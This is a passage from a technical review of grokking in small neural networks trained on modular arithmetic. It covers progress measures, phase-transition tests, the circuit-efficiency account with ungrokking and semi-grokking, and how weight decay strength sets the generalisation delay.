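Researchers must work out the finished circuit before they can calculate restricted and excluded loss. Even on modular addition, the key frequencies vary with the random initialisation, so researchers can calculate these losses for early training only after the run has ended. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one task, took considerable manual work and cannot predict when the change will happen.

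He and colleagues use a measure that needs less advance knowledge. For a neuron with Fourier components ν, it is

Σν⁴ / (Σν²)²

which equals 1 if the neuron uses one component and 1/n if it uses n components equally. This requires knowing that Fourier components matter but not which ones will win.

Researchers also use general measures of a network's internal structure, often recorded at the moment of grokking. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, a single-author preprint from July, Truong (2026) argues that these measurements can be badly wrong because the structure is still changing at that point. Truong focuses on effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that the embedding uses. If it uses n equally strong directions, the effective rank is n.

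Truong trained two-layer networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 updates, holding the weight norm at various multiples of the value that freely trained networks reach at grokking. In the addition networks that grokked fastest, effective rank was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90% and eventually fell to about 7. Across the networks that fully generalised, effective rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value. Networks with similar ranks at grokking could also end training with very different ones. At two neighbouring weight-norm settings, the ranks were 46 and 48 at grokking but 42 and 12 after long training.

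The rank settled about 18,000 updates after grokking on addition and 17,000 on multiplication. The exact delay depends on how close the rank must be to its final value to count as settled, but it was at least 10,000 updates. Transformers trained to convergence showed a smaller error, with readings 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. In a separate comparison with few random starts, adding layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, reduced the share of compression that was complete at grokking from 87% to 25%.

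Even after long training, a measurement can look final when the network will still change. In some of Truong's networks with weak weight decay, effective rank fell, held steady near 22 after grokking, and much later fell again, to about 4.

This criticism applies less to restricted loss. Nanda and colleagues tracked it through the whole run and took their key frequencies from a network trained for 40,000 epochs, 26,000 of them after cleanup. Truong treats such circuit measures as complementary and cites a measure of Fourier structure that reaches its final level 500 to 3,000 updates before grokking. Different parts of the network's structure can therefore change before or after accuracy does, and no single measure shows when the circuit forms.

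Researchers can use compression to track a network throughout training without first identifying the generalising circuit. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It cannot be computed, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) estimates the complexity of network weights this way, using compression that discards unimportant detail. Complexity rises while the network memorises and falls when it generalises. In networks trained without regularisation, complexity also rose, but the networks never reached a simpler solution and never generalised.

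*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), a preprint, reports that geometric and algorithmic measures of complexity fall together when a network generalises. It derives a sharp transition in a simplified model, but offers the same mechanism for transformers only as a hypothesis. The fall in complexity is good evidence that the later solution is simpler, but not that the simplification causes generalisation.

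### Synergy between neurons

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked at how neurons work together. Their measure, called O-information, compares the information in a group of variables with the information in its parts:

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ_j [H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and n is the number of variables. A positive Ω means the variables mostly repeat the same information (redundancy). A negative Ω means the group carries information that smaller groups don't (synergy). For example, three copies of one random bit give Ω = 1. Two independent random bits and a third that records whether they differ give Ω = −1, because knowing one bit reveals nothing about either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third.

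One team trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, grouped similar neurons into ten clusters and searched for the most synergistic and most redundant combinations. With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose early, fell, and then rose again. Test accuracy improved after the second rise, as synergy declined and redundancy grew. With a weight decay of 2, the first rise led directly to generalisation. The order resembles circuit formation followed by cleanup, although the measure doesn't use Fourier analysis.

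Networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and never grokked, so an early peak in synergy might predict grokking. Clauw and colleagues call these findings preliminary and say the prediction needs more models and statistical tests. They also trained the synergistic neurons on their own, and these networks generalised too. But in the models where synergy was strongest, the remaining neurons performed similarly, which weakens the case that synergy causes generalisation.

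### Is grokking a phase transition?

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a large system's average properties as some condition, such as temperature or volume, varies smoothly. The change is strictly abrupt only in an infinitely large system, and in a finite one it is smoothed out. A steep curve from a single network therefore can't establish a phase transition. Researchers have to enlarge the system and check whether the change keeps getting steeper or reaches a limit.

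Clauw and colleagues don't provide that evidence, because they identified their phases in a network of one size and left wider and deeper networks to future work. They use "phase transition" to describe a reorganisation among neurons, which may be real even if it isn't a phase transition in the physical sense.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, do derive a transition that sharpens with size. They consider networks trained with weight decay and random noise until the distribution of their weights stops changing, a state called equilibrium. A quantity Φ measures how strongly a neuron has picked up a useful feature. For modular addition, this is the strength of a Fourier component. The probability of a given Φ has the form

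p(Φ) ∝ exp(−d S(Φ))

where d grows with the size of the system and S is a function with one or more minima. If S is 0.1 higher at one minimum than at another, the higher one is 0.37 times as likely when d is 10 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times as likely when d is 1,000. In a large system, a slight change in S can therefore move neurons from one minimum to a quite different one. This is a first-order transition, like the change from vapour to water.

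At first, the only minimum that matters is at Φ = 0, where neurons have not learned the feature. More data or less noise lowers the minima away from zero until they matter too. The system then enters a mixed phase in which only some neurons have learned the feature, much as droplets form in vapour. These neurons reduce the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the others to learn it and keeps the minima balanced over a range of conditions. Beyond that range, all the neurons learn the feature.

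Rubin and colleagues tested the theory by training 200 networks at each of several sizes to reproduce a cubic function. As the networks and data grew together, the transition to learning the cubic part became sharper. For modular addition, they solved the theory's equations numerically with a modulus of 401. The mixed phase began when the noise parameter fell to about 0.227 and ended at about 0.175, and the error fell by 30% over that range.

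This transition happens as noise, data or network width changes, whereas grokking happens as training continues under fixed conditions. The main calculation also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible data, which removes the gap between training and test performance, although separate simulations in the appendix do show one. A first-order transition could in principle produce a delay, because a system can stay in its old state long after another becomes more likely, as supercooled water does. But an equilibrium theory does not estimate how long the delay would last.

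Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, study two simpler, solvable models that do describe training over time. They derive exact formulas for the probability of grokking and the distribution of grokking times. Their results show that a genuine transition is possible, but not that transformers learning modular addition undergo one.

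Bi, Zhang and colleagues set out a test for transformers in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026). They keep the network fixed and use the modulus p as the size of the system, because changing the network's width or depth would compare different kinds of model. They vary the share of all pairs in the training set. At the end of training, they measure how much of the variation in the network's internal activations lies in the five strongest directions.

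Their test has several steps, and the claim of a phase transition can fail at any of them:

- The change should become steeper as p grows.
- A statistic of the variation between random starts, the Binder cumulant, should give curves for different p that cross at the same training share.
- The peak in that variation should keep growing with p instead of levelling off.

The team used 13 primes from 53 to 251, with 50 random starts for each condition. The change became steeper, and the curves crossed near a training share of 39%. In a finer set of runs with six primes up to 397, the curves crossed near 42%, and the spread between crossings fell from 5.7 to 1.9 percentage points. In both sets, a power law that grows without limit fitted the peaks better than a curve that levels off.

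The power law fit better by a wider margin in the finer runs, with a difference of 16.8 in the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure for comparing fits. If each prime contributed one peak, the fit uses six points, and the levelling curve's squared error was about 16 times the power law's. The test considers only one simple form of levelling off, and p varies less than tenfold. It supports a phase transition in this setting, but it can't show what would happen at much larger p, where a fixed network might run out of capacity.

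The type of transition remains uncertain. The Binder cumulant became strongly negative at the two largest primes, which suggests a first-order transition. But such a transition should also produce two distinct groups of networks near the crossing, and Bi and colleagues found only one group.

Other tests use different definitions of size. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) varies the width of the network and studies bursts in its gradients, called avalanches. The exponent relating the largest burst to network size rises continuously from below 1 to about 1.2 during training. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) finds an exponent of 1.02 around the time of grokking, but describes it as an average over different behaviour before and after the transition. Both are preprints, and neither exponent shows that test accuracy rises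 more steeply as size increases.

The evidence is even thinner when weight decay is varied. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), also a preprint, tests whether the time to grok grows as a power law near a critical weight decay. Its comparison across network sizes uses only three weight decay values, which the paper acknowledges are too few for a full scaling test.

Most of these tests concern the final state of training or the structure of the gradients. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), a preprint from October, addresses the original question more directly by examining test accuracy over time. It predicts that the rise becomes narrower as p grows, when training time is suitably rescaled, and reports that curves from 350 runs line up best with an exponent near the predicted one. If independent experiments confirm this, the jump in accuracy would be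 a phase transition in training time as well as in the amount of data. The circuit could still form gradually, since it can grow smoothly in every finite network while the rise in accuracy becomes steeper from one size to the next.

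## Why does the generalising circuit displace memorisation?

Varma, Shah and colleagues argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that the generalising circuit displaces memorisation because it is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits for the same weight norm. Both circuits fit the training data, but under weight decay the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

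The team, from Google DeepMind, lists three conditions for grokking:

- The network can fit its training data either by memorising or with a circuit that generalises.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- Training strengthens memorisation faster at first.

To check that these are enough, they simulated two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by an adjustable strength. One table gives the right answer to every question, while the other is right on the training examples but gives wrong answers with high confidence on the rest. Each strength is the product of two numbers, so a small starting value for either number slows the growth of the other. One of these numbers starts at 0.005 for the generalising table and 1 for the memorising table, so the generalising table's contribution initially grows 40,000 times more slowly.

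With all three conditions in place, the generalising table took until step 2,500 to start growing significantly. It then replaced the memorising table, and test loss fell late. When the generalising table was the less efficient one, test loss never fell. When both tables started with equal values, test loss fell immediately. The simulation shows that the conditions can produce grokking, but it does not show that real networks meet them.

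### How weight decay divides the logit

Suppose the two circuits use separate weights, so that their squared norms add up. Suppose also that logits grow in proportion to norm, with 10 units of logit per unit of norm from the generalising circuit and 1 from memorisation. To reach a total logit of z at the lowest cost, the norms n_g and n_m must minimise

n_g² + n_m²  subject to  10 n_g + n_m = z

Raising the logit increases the squared norm at a rate of 2n_g/10 per unit through the generalising circuit and 2n_m per unit through memorisation. These rates are equal when the squared norm is at its minimum, so n_g = 10 n_m. If the total logit z is 101, the norms are 10 and 1, and the generalising circuit supplies 100 of the 101 units. The squared norm is then 101, compared with 102.01 for the generalising circuit alone and 10,201 for memorisation alone. Memorisation keeps a small share because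 getting a little logit from a circuit with almost no norm adds very little to the squared norm.

Logits usually grow faster than linearly with the weights. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight quadruples the output. A path through such a network with weights u and v contributes uv to the logit and u² + v² to the squared norm. For a given uv, the squared norm is smallest when u = v, where it equals 2uv. Each unit of logit therefore adds the same amount to the squared norm. If the generalising circuit produces ten times as much logit for the same squared norm, producing any of the logit by memorisation takes ten times the squared norm. The least-norm solution therefore uses the generalising circuit alone.

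Varma and colleagues prove a general version. If logits grow as the norm to the power κ, and P is the norm that a circuit needs for one unit of logit, then for κ below 2 every circuit keeps a share proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

When κ is 2 or more, the lowest-norm mix takes none of the logit from any circuit less efficient than the best one. The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. Memorisation needed twice the norm of generalisation to produce the same logit, so the lowest-norm mix takes 8/9 of the logit from the generalising table.

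The proof assumes that the circuits give identical logits on the training data and that training minimises the loss plus a penalty on the norm. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. The team trained its transformers with AdamW, whose decoupled weight decay does not generally minimise such a sum. The theorem is therefore a good guide to which circuit gains weight, but not to each circuit's exact share.

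### The critical dataset size

A rule takes the same parameter norm to implement however many examples it covers. Memorisation has to change whenever a new training example contradicts the stored answers, and fitting that example usually takes more norm. Varma and colleagues therefore expect the norm needed to memorise to rise with the number of training examples, D, while the norm needed to generalise stays constant. The two are equal at the critical dataset size, D_crit. Below D_crit, memorising takes less norm than generalising, even in a network that could learn the rule.

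A simplified model shows how the balance shifts. If each memorised example has its own weights and needs a squared norm of c² for one unit of logit, then D examples need c²D. Setting this equal to the squared norm that the generalising circuit needs gives

D_crit = P_gen² / c²

By the theorem above, the ratio of the generalising circuit's logit to the memorising circuit's is (D/D_crit)^(κ/(2 − κ)) for κ below 2. The table gives the generalising circuit's share of the logit.

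| Training examples | κ = 1 | κ = 1.5 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of D_crit | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| D_crit | 50% | 50% | Any share |
| Twice D_crit | 67% | 89% | 100% |

The strength of weight decay, λ, does not appear in these formulas because it scales the penalty on both circuits equally. The team therefore predicts that, as long as λ is above zero, changing it should not affect the critical dataset size, though it may affect how long the switch to generalising takes.

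Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 to measure separately the norm that each circuit needs. Networks trained on random answers could only memorise. For the generalising circuit, they used large training sets and kept networks in which the Fourier algorithm accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. To produce a given correct logit, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, but the generalising networks did not.

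Efficiency varied widely between random starts, however, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones. The team suspects that circuits with different key frequencies differ in efficiency. The critical dataset size then depends on the particular run as well as the task.

Memorising more data also takes longer. The preprint *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports that the time to fit random answers depends mainly on f, the information in those answers as a fraction of what the network can store. The fitted curve is about 12 exp(11.1f) epochs, which is 37 epochs at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half. This result supports the idea that memorisation gets harder with more data, but it measures training time rather than weight norm, so it doesn't show that weight decay is what removes memorisation.

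### Ungrokking

If the amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient, taking data away from a network that has generalised should make it memorise again. Varma and colleagues named this effect ungrokking and tested it by training networks on all 12,769 pairs modulo 113, then training them further on a small subset. In one set of runs they used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten random starts for each.

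On the smallest subsets, training accuracy stayed at 100%, but accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to near zero, even though the network had earlier trained on them. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new data (catastrophic forgetting), but here there were no new examples, and the remaining ones were all consistent with the rule that the network lost.

Final accuracy changed sharply with subset size, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost identical. The team repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and permutations, with 100,000 further updates each. Accuracy fell below 100% in many of them, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the turning point again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

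Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account, because the team predicted it in advance and because it does not follow from some rival explanations. If grokking were only a slow search for a good solution, there would be no obvious reason for a network to lose that solution after finding it.

### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits need about the same parameter norm to produce the same logits, and a network might end up with either one or a mixture. With a mixture, test accuracy would rise late but only to a middling level, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Their theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, so its absence would not have been evidence against the theory.

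They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12–16% of the table. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size because networks take far longer to generalise as the data shrinks. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking. One of their examples finished with a test accuracy of 83%.

Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In a run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100% as the weight norm dropped suddenly. The team attributes this to training having found a more efficient version of the generalising circuit. They also guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training, in which case the middling accuracy is a long pause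 rather than a final balance between circuits.

A bigger difficulty is that a network's final state depends on its starting point, which it wouldn't if efficiency alone decided the outcome. A semi-grokking run reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that started out generalising ended at about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Those networks also ended with lower training loss than networks trained from random starts on the same subsets, so training from a random start had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", since the random start and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

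### Separating the two parts of a network

The efficiency account treats a network as two circuits whose contributions add up. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for these circuits among individual neurons. Their task was sparse parity, in which each input is a list of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three values to multiply. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, and they trained it using SGD with a weight decay of 0.01.

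At each stage of training, the team deleted as many of the neurons with the smallest incoming weights as it could without changing the network's predictions. Before the network generalised, its predictions depended on a large part of the hidden layer. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. Shortly before test accuracy jumped, the norm of these few neurons began to grow rapidly, while the norm of the rest of the layer slowly shrank. The two parts also made different predictions, and the agreement between the large part and the full network fell after the jump.

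This matches the transfer of weight that the efficiency account describes, but the pattern is partly a result of the method, because neurons chosen for having the largest final weights are likely to be ones whose weights grew. It is more informative that so few neurons can together reproduce the whole network's answers. Merrill and colleagues did not measure how large a logit each part produced per unit of weight norm, so their experiment supports competition between parts but does not establish that efficiency decides the outcome.

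They also caution that the earlier, larger part is "not exactly memorizing". Before grokking, a transformer trained on modular addition apparently got an unseen pair right if the training set contained the same pair in reverse order, as He and colleagues' network did. On division, where order matters, test accuracy was close to zero.

False training answers make the two parts easier to tell apart, because the rule and the memorised answers then disagree. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 500 neurons on half of all sums modulo 97 and replaced 35% of the answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned both the rule and the false answers, as did the network in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*.

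The neurons fell into two groups. Some had weights dominated by one frequency, as the generalising solution requires, and others had no clear periodic pattern. Doshi and colleagues ranked the neurons by how periodic they were, using the same measure of concentration that He and colleagues later used to follow training, and deleted them one at a time. Deleting the least periodic neurons first reduced accuracy on the false answers, while accuracy on true training answers and unseen sums stayed high. When they deleted the most periodic neurons first, the network lost the rule and kept the false answers. Memorisation and generalisation can therefore occupy different neurons in the same network, which supports treating them as separate circuits.

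Here too, increasing the weight decay removed the false answers and kept the rule, up to a point. With a decay of 5 some false answers remained, and with a decay of 15 almost none did, so accuracy was 100% on the test set but about 65% on the partly false training set. Under regularisation, the network first reached high accuracy on both sets, and later its training accuracy dropped abruptly as it lost the false answers. In ordinary grokking, losing the memorised answers does not lower training accuracy, because the rule gives the same answer on every training example.

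Stronger decay also allowed networks to generalise from a smaller share of the table. This seems to conflict with the prediction that decay strength doesn't affect the critical dataset size. But the comparison included networks with no decay, and training lasted only 2,000 updates, so the result may reflect faster generalisation rather than a different final state. With a decay of 20, the network generalised, but then its weights shrank towards zero and its accuracy fell to chance on both the training and test sets.

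### Why memorisation comes first

Efficiency doesn't explain why the generalising circuit develops more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues build this difference in speed into their simulation and list its cause among their open questions. Without the difference there would be no delay, so a large part of what makes grokking surprising remains unexplained.

In the online discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry suggest that memorising one example is like learning a tiny circuit, which starts easily because it needs roughly one adjustable direction in the weights. A general circuit needs many weights to line up, and until they do, the gradients that would build it mostly cancel out. Once the circuit is partly formed, strengthening it reduces the loss on many examples at once, so its growth speeds up. This explanation fits the feedback between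 layers in the simplified equations for Fourier modes, but Kaarel and Dmitry offer it as a heuristic and do not test it.

Memorisation also doesn't always come first. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures the speed of the two processes separately, using modular division for generalisation and the same amount of data with random answers for memorisation. Small transformers generalised with no delay, even when they had the capacity to memorise the whole training set. Larger ones memorised faster, and a consistent delay appeared near, but not exactly at, the size where fitting random answers became quicker than learning division.

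The preprint's fitted curves also predicted that for moduli above about 168, no network size would consistently produce a delay. For moduli 197 and 199, none of the tested sizes had a delay in all ten runs. These results support the view that a delay requires memorisation to be faster, and show that whether it is faster depends on network size as well as the task. However, the two measured times are not completely independent, because a network may memorise some examples while it learns division.

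Memorisation and generalisation can also overlap. In the preprint *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers to fill in a table of scores for aligning two short DNA strings. They added four random bits to each answer, and the network could only memorise these bits. With small training sets, the network fitted the tables and the random bits at about the same rate. With larger ones, it fitted the tables first, although they were much longer, and took more updates to memorise the bits.

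When test accuracy was starting to rise, training accuracy on the tables roughly equalled accuracy on unseen tables plus accuracy on the random bits. This suggests that the rule and memorisation were both helping to fit the training set well before memorisation was complete. The sum no longer matches training accuracy once test accuracy is high.

### The outcome and the timing

Comparing the two solutions can show which has the lower total loss, but not how long training takes to reach it. Neither the theorem nor the critical dataset size involves training time. Varma and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that they cannot explain why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.

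In one grokking run that Varma and colleagues measured, the generalising circuit grew well before test loss fell, as Nanda and colleagues had also found. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm peaked. By step 1,500 the generalising circuit contributed more to the correct logit than memorisation did, but test loss began to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both contributions grew while the norm fell, so the network was becoming more efficient overall, not just moving weight from one circuit to the other. Varma and colleagues warn that their measure tends to overstate the generalising circuit's contribution, so the true crossover may have come later.

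More data doesn't always speed up the change from memorising to generalising, even though it makes memorisation less efficient. Networks trained by So and colleagues learned the alignment task in the fewest updates at an intermediate dataset size and needed more updates with larger datasets. Multiplication of three-digit numbers showed no such slowdown. The efficiency account does not predict this difference between tasks.

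Varma and colleagues suggest that how fast the generalising circuit displaces memorisation depends on the combined strength of weight decay and any other effects that favour that circuit. This is reasonable, but it doesn't give the number of updates the change takes. A formula for the delay requires a model of how the weights change during training.

### Is weight norm the right cost?

The account also depends on using weight norm to measure a circuit's efficiency, but networks sometimes generalise while their norm rises. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025), a workshop paper, presents such a case as evidence against explanations that rely on weight decay or a shrinking norm. The experiment used distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher network's output probabilities. The teacher had already grokked addition and subtraction modulo 113, and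 the student trained on the same operations modulo 107.

When trained on 20% of the pairs, students without a teacher did not generalise within 30,000 updates, with or without weight decay. Students with a teacher generalised quickly even without weight decay, and their weight norm kept rising, so a falling norm isn't necessary for generalisation. This is weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, because efficiency is the ratio of logit to norm and can improve while both increase. A teacher also supplies information about the general solution that the training answers alone do not contain, so the choice between circuits is no longer the same.

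Singh and colleagues describe their training sets as below the critical size, which they put at about 25% of the table. But 20% of the pairs modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples, more than the largest training set in the semi-grokking experiment, where many networks generalised after millions of epochs. The threshold they observed is probably a limit on what a network can learn within 30,000 updates, rather than the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

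Other regularisation methods also favour the general solution. In the experiments with false answers, dropout increased the share of periodic neurons much as weight decay did. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence. In the online discussion, Dmitry reports, without giving figures, that Adam and higher learning rates not only sped up training in his own modular addition experiments but also led to more generalisation and less memorisation.

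Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, because it relies on weight decay and grokking also occurs without it. They propose that gradient descent itself tends towards efficient circuits, and that other limits on a network, such as interference between circuits, could play the role of norm. Defining efficiency more broadly than by norm would let the explanation cover more cases, but it would also make the explanation harder to test, because researchers can predict the critical dataset size only if they can measure efficiency.

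## How does the strength of weight decay change the delay?

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each update multiplies a weight that receives no gradient by 1 − ηλ, so the weight halves about every 0.693/(ηλ) updates. When η is 0.001, this half-life is 693 updates for λ = 1 and 6,930 for λ = 0.1. If a network generalises only after decay has shrunk its memorising weights, the delay should last a roughly constant number of half-lives, which makes it proportional to 1/(ηλ).

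This holds fairly well over a limited range of λ. With weaker decay, networks memorise the training data but don't generalise before training ends. As λ rises, they generalise late, then progressively sooner, until in some setups they generalise almost as soon as they fit the training data. If decay is too strong, they can't fit the training data at all.

### From too little decay to too much

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, a preprint from March 2026, Truong, Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on half of all sums modulo 97. They used AdamW with a learning rate of η = 0.001 and ten random starts for each λ. They report the mean generalisation time, counted from the start of training. The delays in the table are approximate and follow from other figures in the paper.

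| λ | Half-life (updates) | Runs that generalised | Mean generalisation time | Mean delay | Delay in half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693,000 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 69,300 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 6,930 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 2,310 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1,390 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 693 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
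| 2.0 | 347 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | – | – |
| 5.0 | 139 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

The failures at λ = 0.01 may only mean that training was too short. The reported runs cover only 15,000 updates, about a fifth of a half-life. If the delay is proportional to 1/λ, these networks would have needed about 120,000 updates. Truong and colleagues instead argue that the weight norm hardly falls at such a small λ, so nothing drives the network away from memorisation. But the squared norm fell by 19%, and decay alone would have reduced it by about 25% in that time.

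The failures at λ = 2 are different. When these networks fitted the training data, their squared norm was about 600, and it didn't fall further. At λ = 1 it was 2,648 at the same stage. The three networks that generalised at λ = 2 took over 100 half-lives to do so, so decay no longer determined the length of the delay.

The usable range of λ varies between networks. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* describes transformers with four layers instead of one, trained on the same task with the same learning rate and the same share of the data. The boundary between memorising and generalising, estimated from a fit to 210 runs, is λ = 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.020. At λ = 0.1, nearly all the networks generalised, taking 1,090 epochs, or about 10,000 updates. At λ = 2, where most of the one-layer networks failed, the four-layer networks generalised in 83 epochs.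 They failed at λ = 10, where all their attention heads produced identical patterns.

The lower boundary was 0.051 for a feed-forward network, 0.037 for an LSTM and 0.014 for Mamba (the last two process a sequence one step at a time). These values apply to a fixed length of training, and longer runs would probably lower them.

Generalisation isn't always permanent. Of 20 transformers trained for 20,000 epochs with weight decay λ between 0.1 and 2, four generalised but later lost their accuracy. These drops in accuracy showed no clear trend with λ.

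### A sixfold fall from a tenfold rise

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 shortened the mean generalisation time only sixfold, from 12,700 updates to 2,100. Truong and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the weight norm. Their formula for the delay is

delay ≈ (1/γ) log(V_mem / V_post)

where γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks, V_mem is the squared norm when the network has fitted its data, V_post is the squared norm after it generalises, and log is the natural logarithm. Stronger decay leaves less norm at fitting, and the team argues that this brings V_mem closer to V_post and changes the expected tenfold fall.

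The measured norms don't support this explanation. V_mem fell fivefold between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, but V_post fell sevenfold, so the logarithm of their ratio rose from 1.94 to 2.28. The formula therefore predicts that the delay falls 8.5-fold, but in the table it falls about twelvefold.

A simpler explanation is that generalisation time includes fitting time, which decay doesn't shorten. Fitting took about 600 updates at λ = 0.1 and 1,100 at λ = 1, where it made up more than half of the total. This is consistent with the team's own linear regression of generalisation time on 1/λ, which has a slope of 1,182 and explains 97% of the variance. Its intercept works out at about 890 updates, close to the time the networks took to fit their data.

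### The grids of Pracher and colleagues

Pracher and colleagues varied η and λ together. They trained 7,560 small feed-forward networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 values of λ. They also trained 1,890 one-block transformers on a 42-by-45 grid. All the networks used SGD with coupled decay and squared error, and those on the same grid had the same random start.

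If generalisation time is proportional to 1/(ηλ), every network with ηλ above some threshold should generalise within a fixed number of updates. On both grids, the boundary between memorising and generalising was close to a line of constant ηλ. The value was 0.00011 for the feed-forward networks, which trained for 24,000 updates, and 0.000017 for the transformers, which trained for 60,000. Over a full training run, these values amount to 3.8 and 1.5 half-lives.

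Among the transformers that generalised, the median time to 80% test accuracy was 1.3 half-lives from the start of training. This is close to the 1.4 to 1.8 half-lives of delay in the AdamW sweep, despite the different optimiser, loss and threshold. Generalisation time also appears to increase linearly with 1/(ηλ) in the team's plots, though they drew the line for comparison and didn't fit it to the data.

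For the feed-forward networks with weak decay, the learning rate needed to generalise fell as λ to the power −1.17, so doubling λ cut it by a factor of 2.25, where an exact match would give 2. The team's theory of how a network's features grow after it has fitted the data predicts that the boundary bends when decay becomes strong. The predicted curve follows the measured one, but the team fitted its four adjustable constants to that same boundary.

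With stronger decay, some networks fitted the training data and then stopped fitting it. One reached 95% training accuracy but ended at 20%. Pracher and colleagues call this outcome forgetting and count it separately from runs that never fitted the data. Very high learning rates also prevented fitting, because the updates became unstable.

### Kataria's weaker dependence

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found that generalisation time depends much less on both settings. This single-author paper covers 384 combinations of task, network width, training share, η and λ. The networks were feed-forward, with two hidden layers, and learned either addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Kataria trained them using AdamW for up to 150,000 updates, with one random start per combination, and fitted a power law to the 297 runs that generalised:

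T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

T is the generalisation time, H is the width and D is the share of the table used for training. The fit explains 73% of the variance in log T. By this formula, a tenfold rise in λ divides T by 4.4, and a tenfold rise in η divides it by 3.2.

The choice of accuracy threshold explains little of the gap between these exponents and −1. Kataria repeated the fit with thresholds from 85% to 99%, and the exponent for λ moved only from −0.60 to −0.68.

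Fitting time probably explains much more. Suppose fitting takes 300 updates and the delay is exactly 1/(ηλ). As ηλ rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the total time falls from 10,300 updates to 1,300, 400 and 310. The first tenfold rise cuts the total by a factor of 7.9 and the last by only 1.3. A single power law fitted to all four totals has an exponent of about −0.5, even though the exponent for the delay alone is −1.

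Kataria's settings cover nearly the same range. The half-life falls from 6,930 updates at the lowest η and λ to 8 at the highest, but even the fast runs took at least 300 updates to generalise. Many of the networks also trained on most of the table, which leaves little or no plateau for decay to shorten.

Kataria's extended fit, which lets the effects of η and λ vary with the training share, also supports this. Its unchanged main exponents suggest that it measures each variable from its average. If so, when networks train on 30% of the table, the exponents are about −0.9 for λ and −0.8 for η. When they train on 97%, the exponents are about −0.4 and −0.2. The dependence is therefore closest to 1/(ηλ) at the 30% share, where grokking is most pronounced.

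Leaving out the 59 runs that never generalised would also flatten the slope. These runs were most common at λ = 0.1, where fewer than 60% of networks generalised. Their generalisation times are unknown but longer than 150,000 updates, so excluding them makes generalisation under weak decay look faster than it is. Kataria also fitted a survival model, which can include unfinished runs, and found effects in the same directions, but this doesn't show how much excluding those runs changes the exponents.

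The optimiser alone can't explain the difference in the λ exponent, because Truong and colleagues also used AdamW and their delays fell slightly faster than 1/λ.

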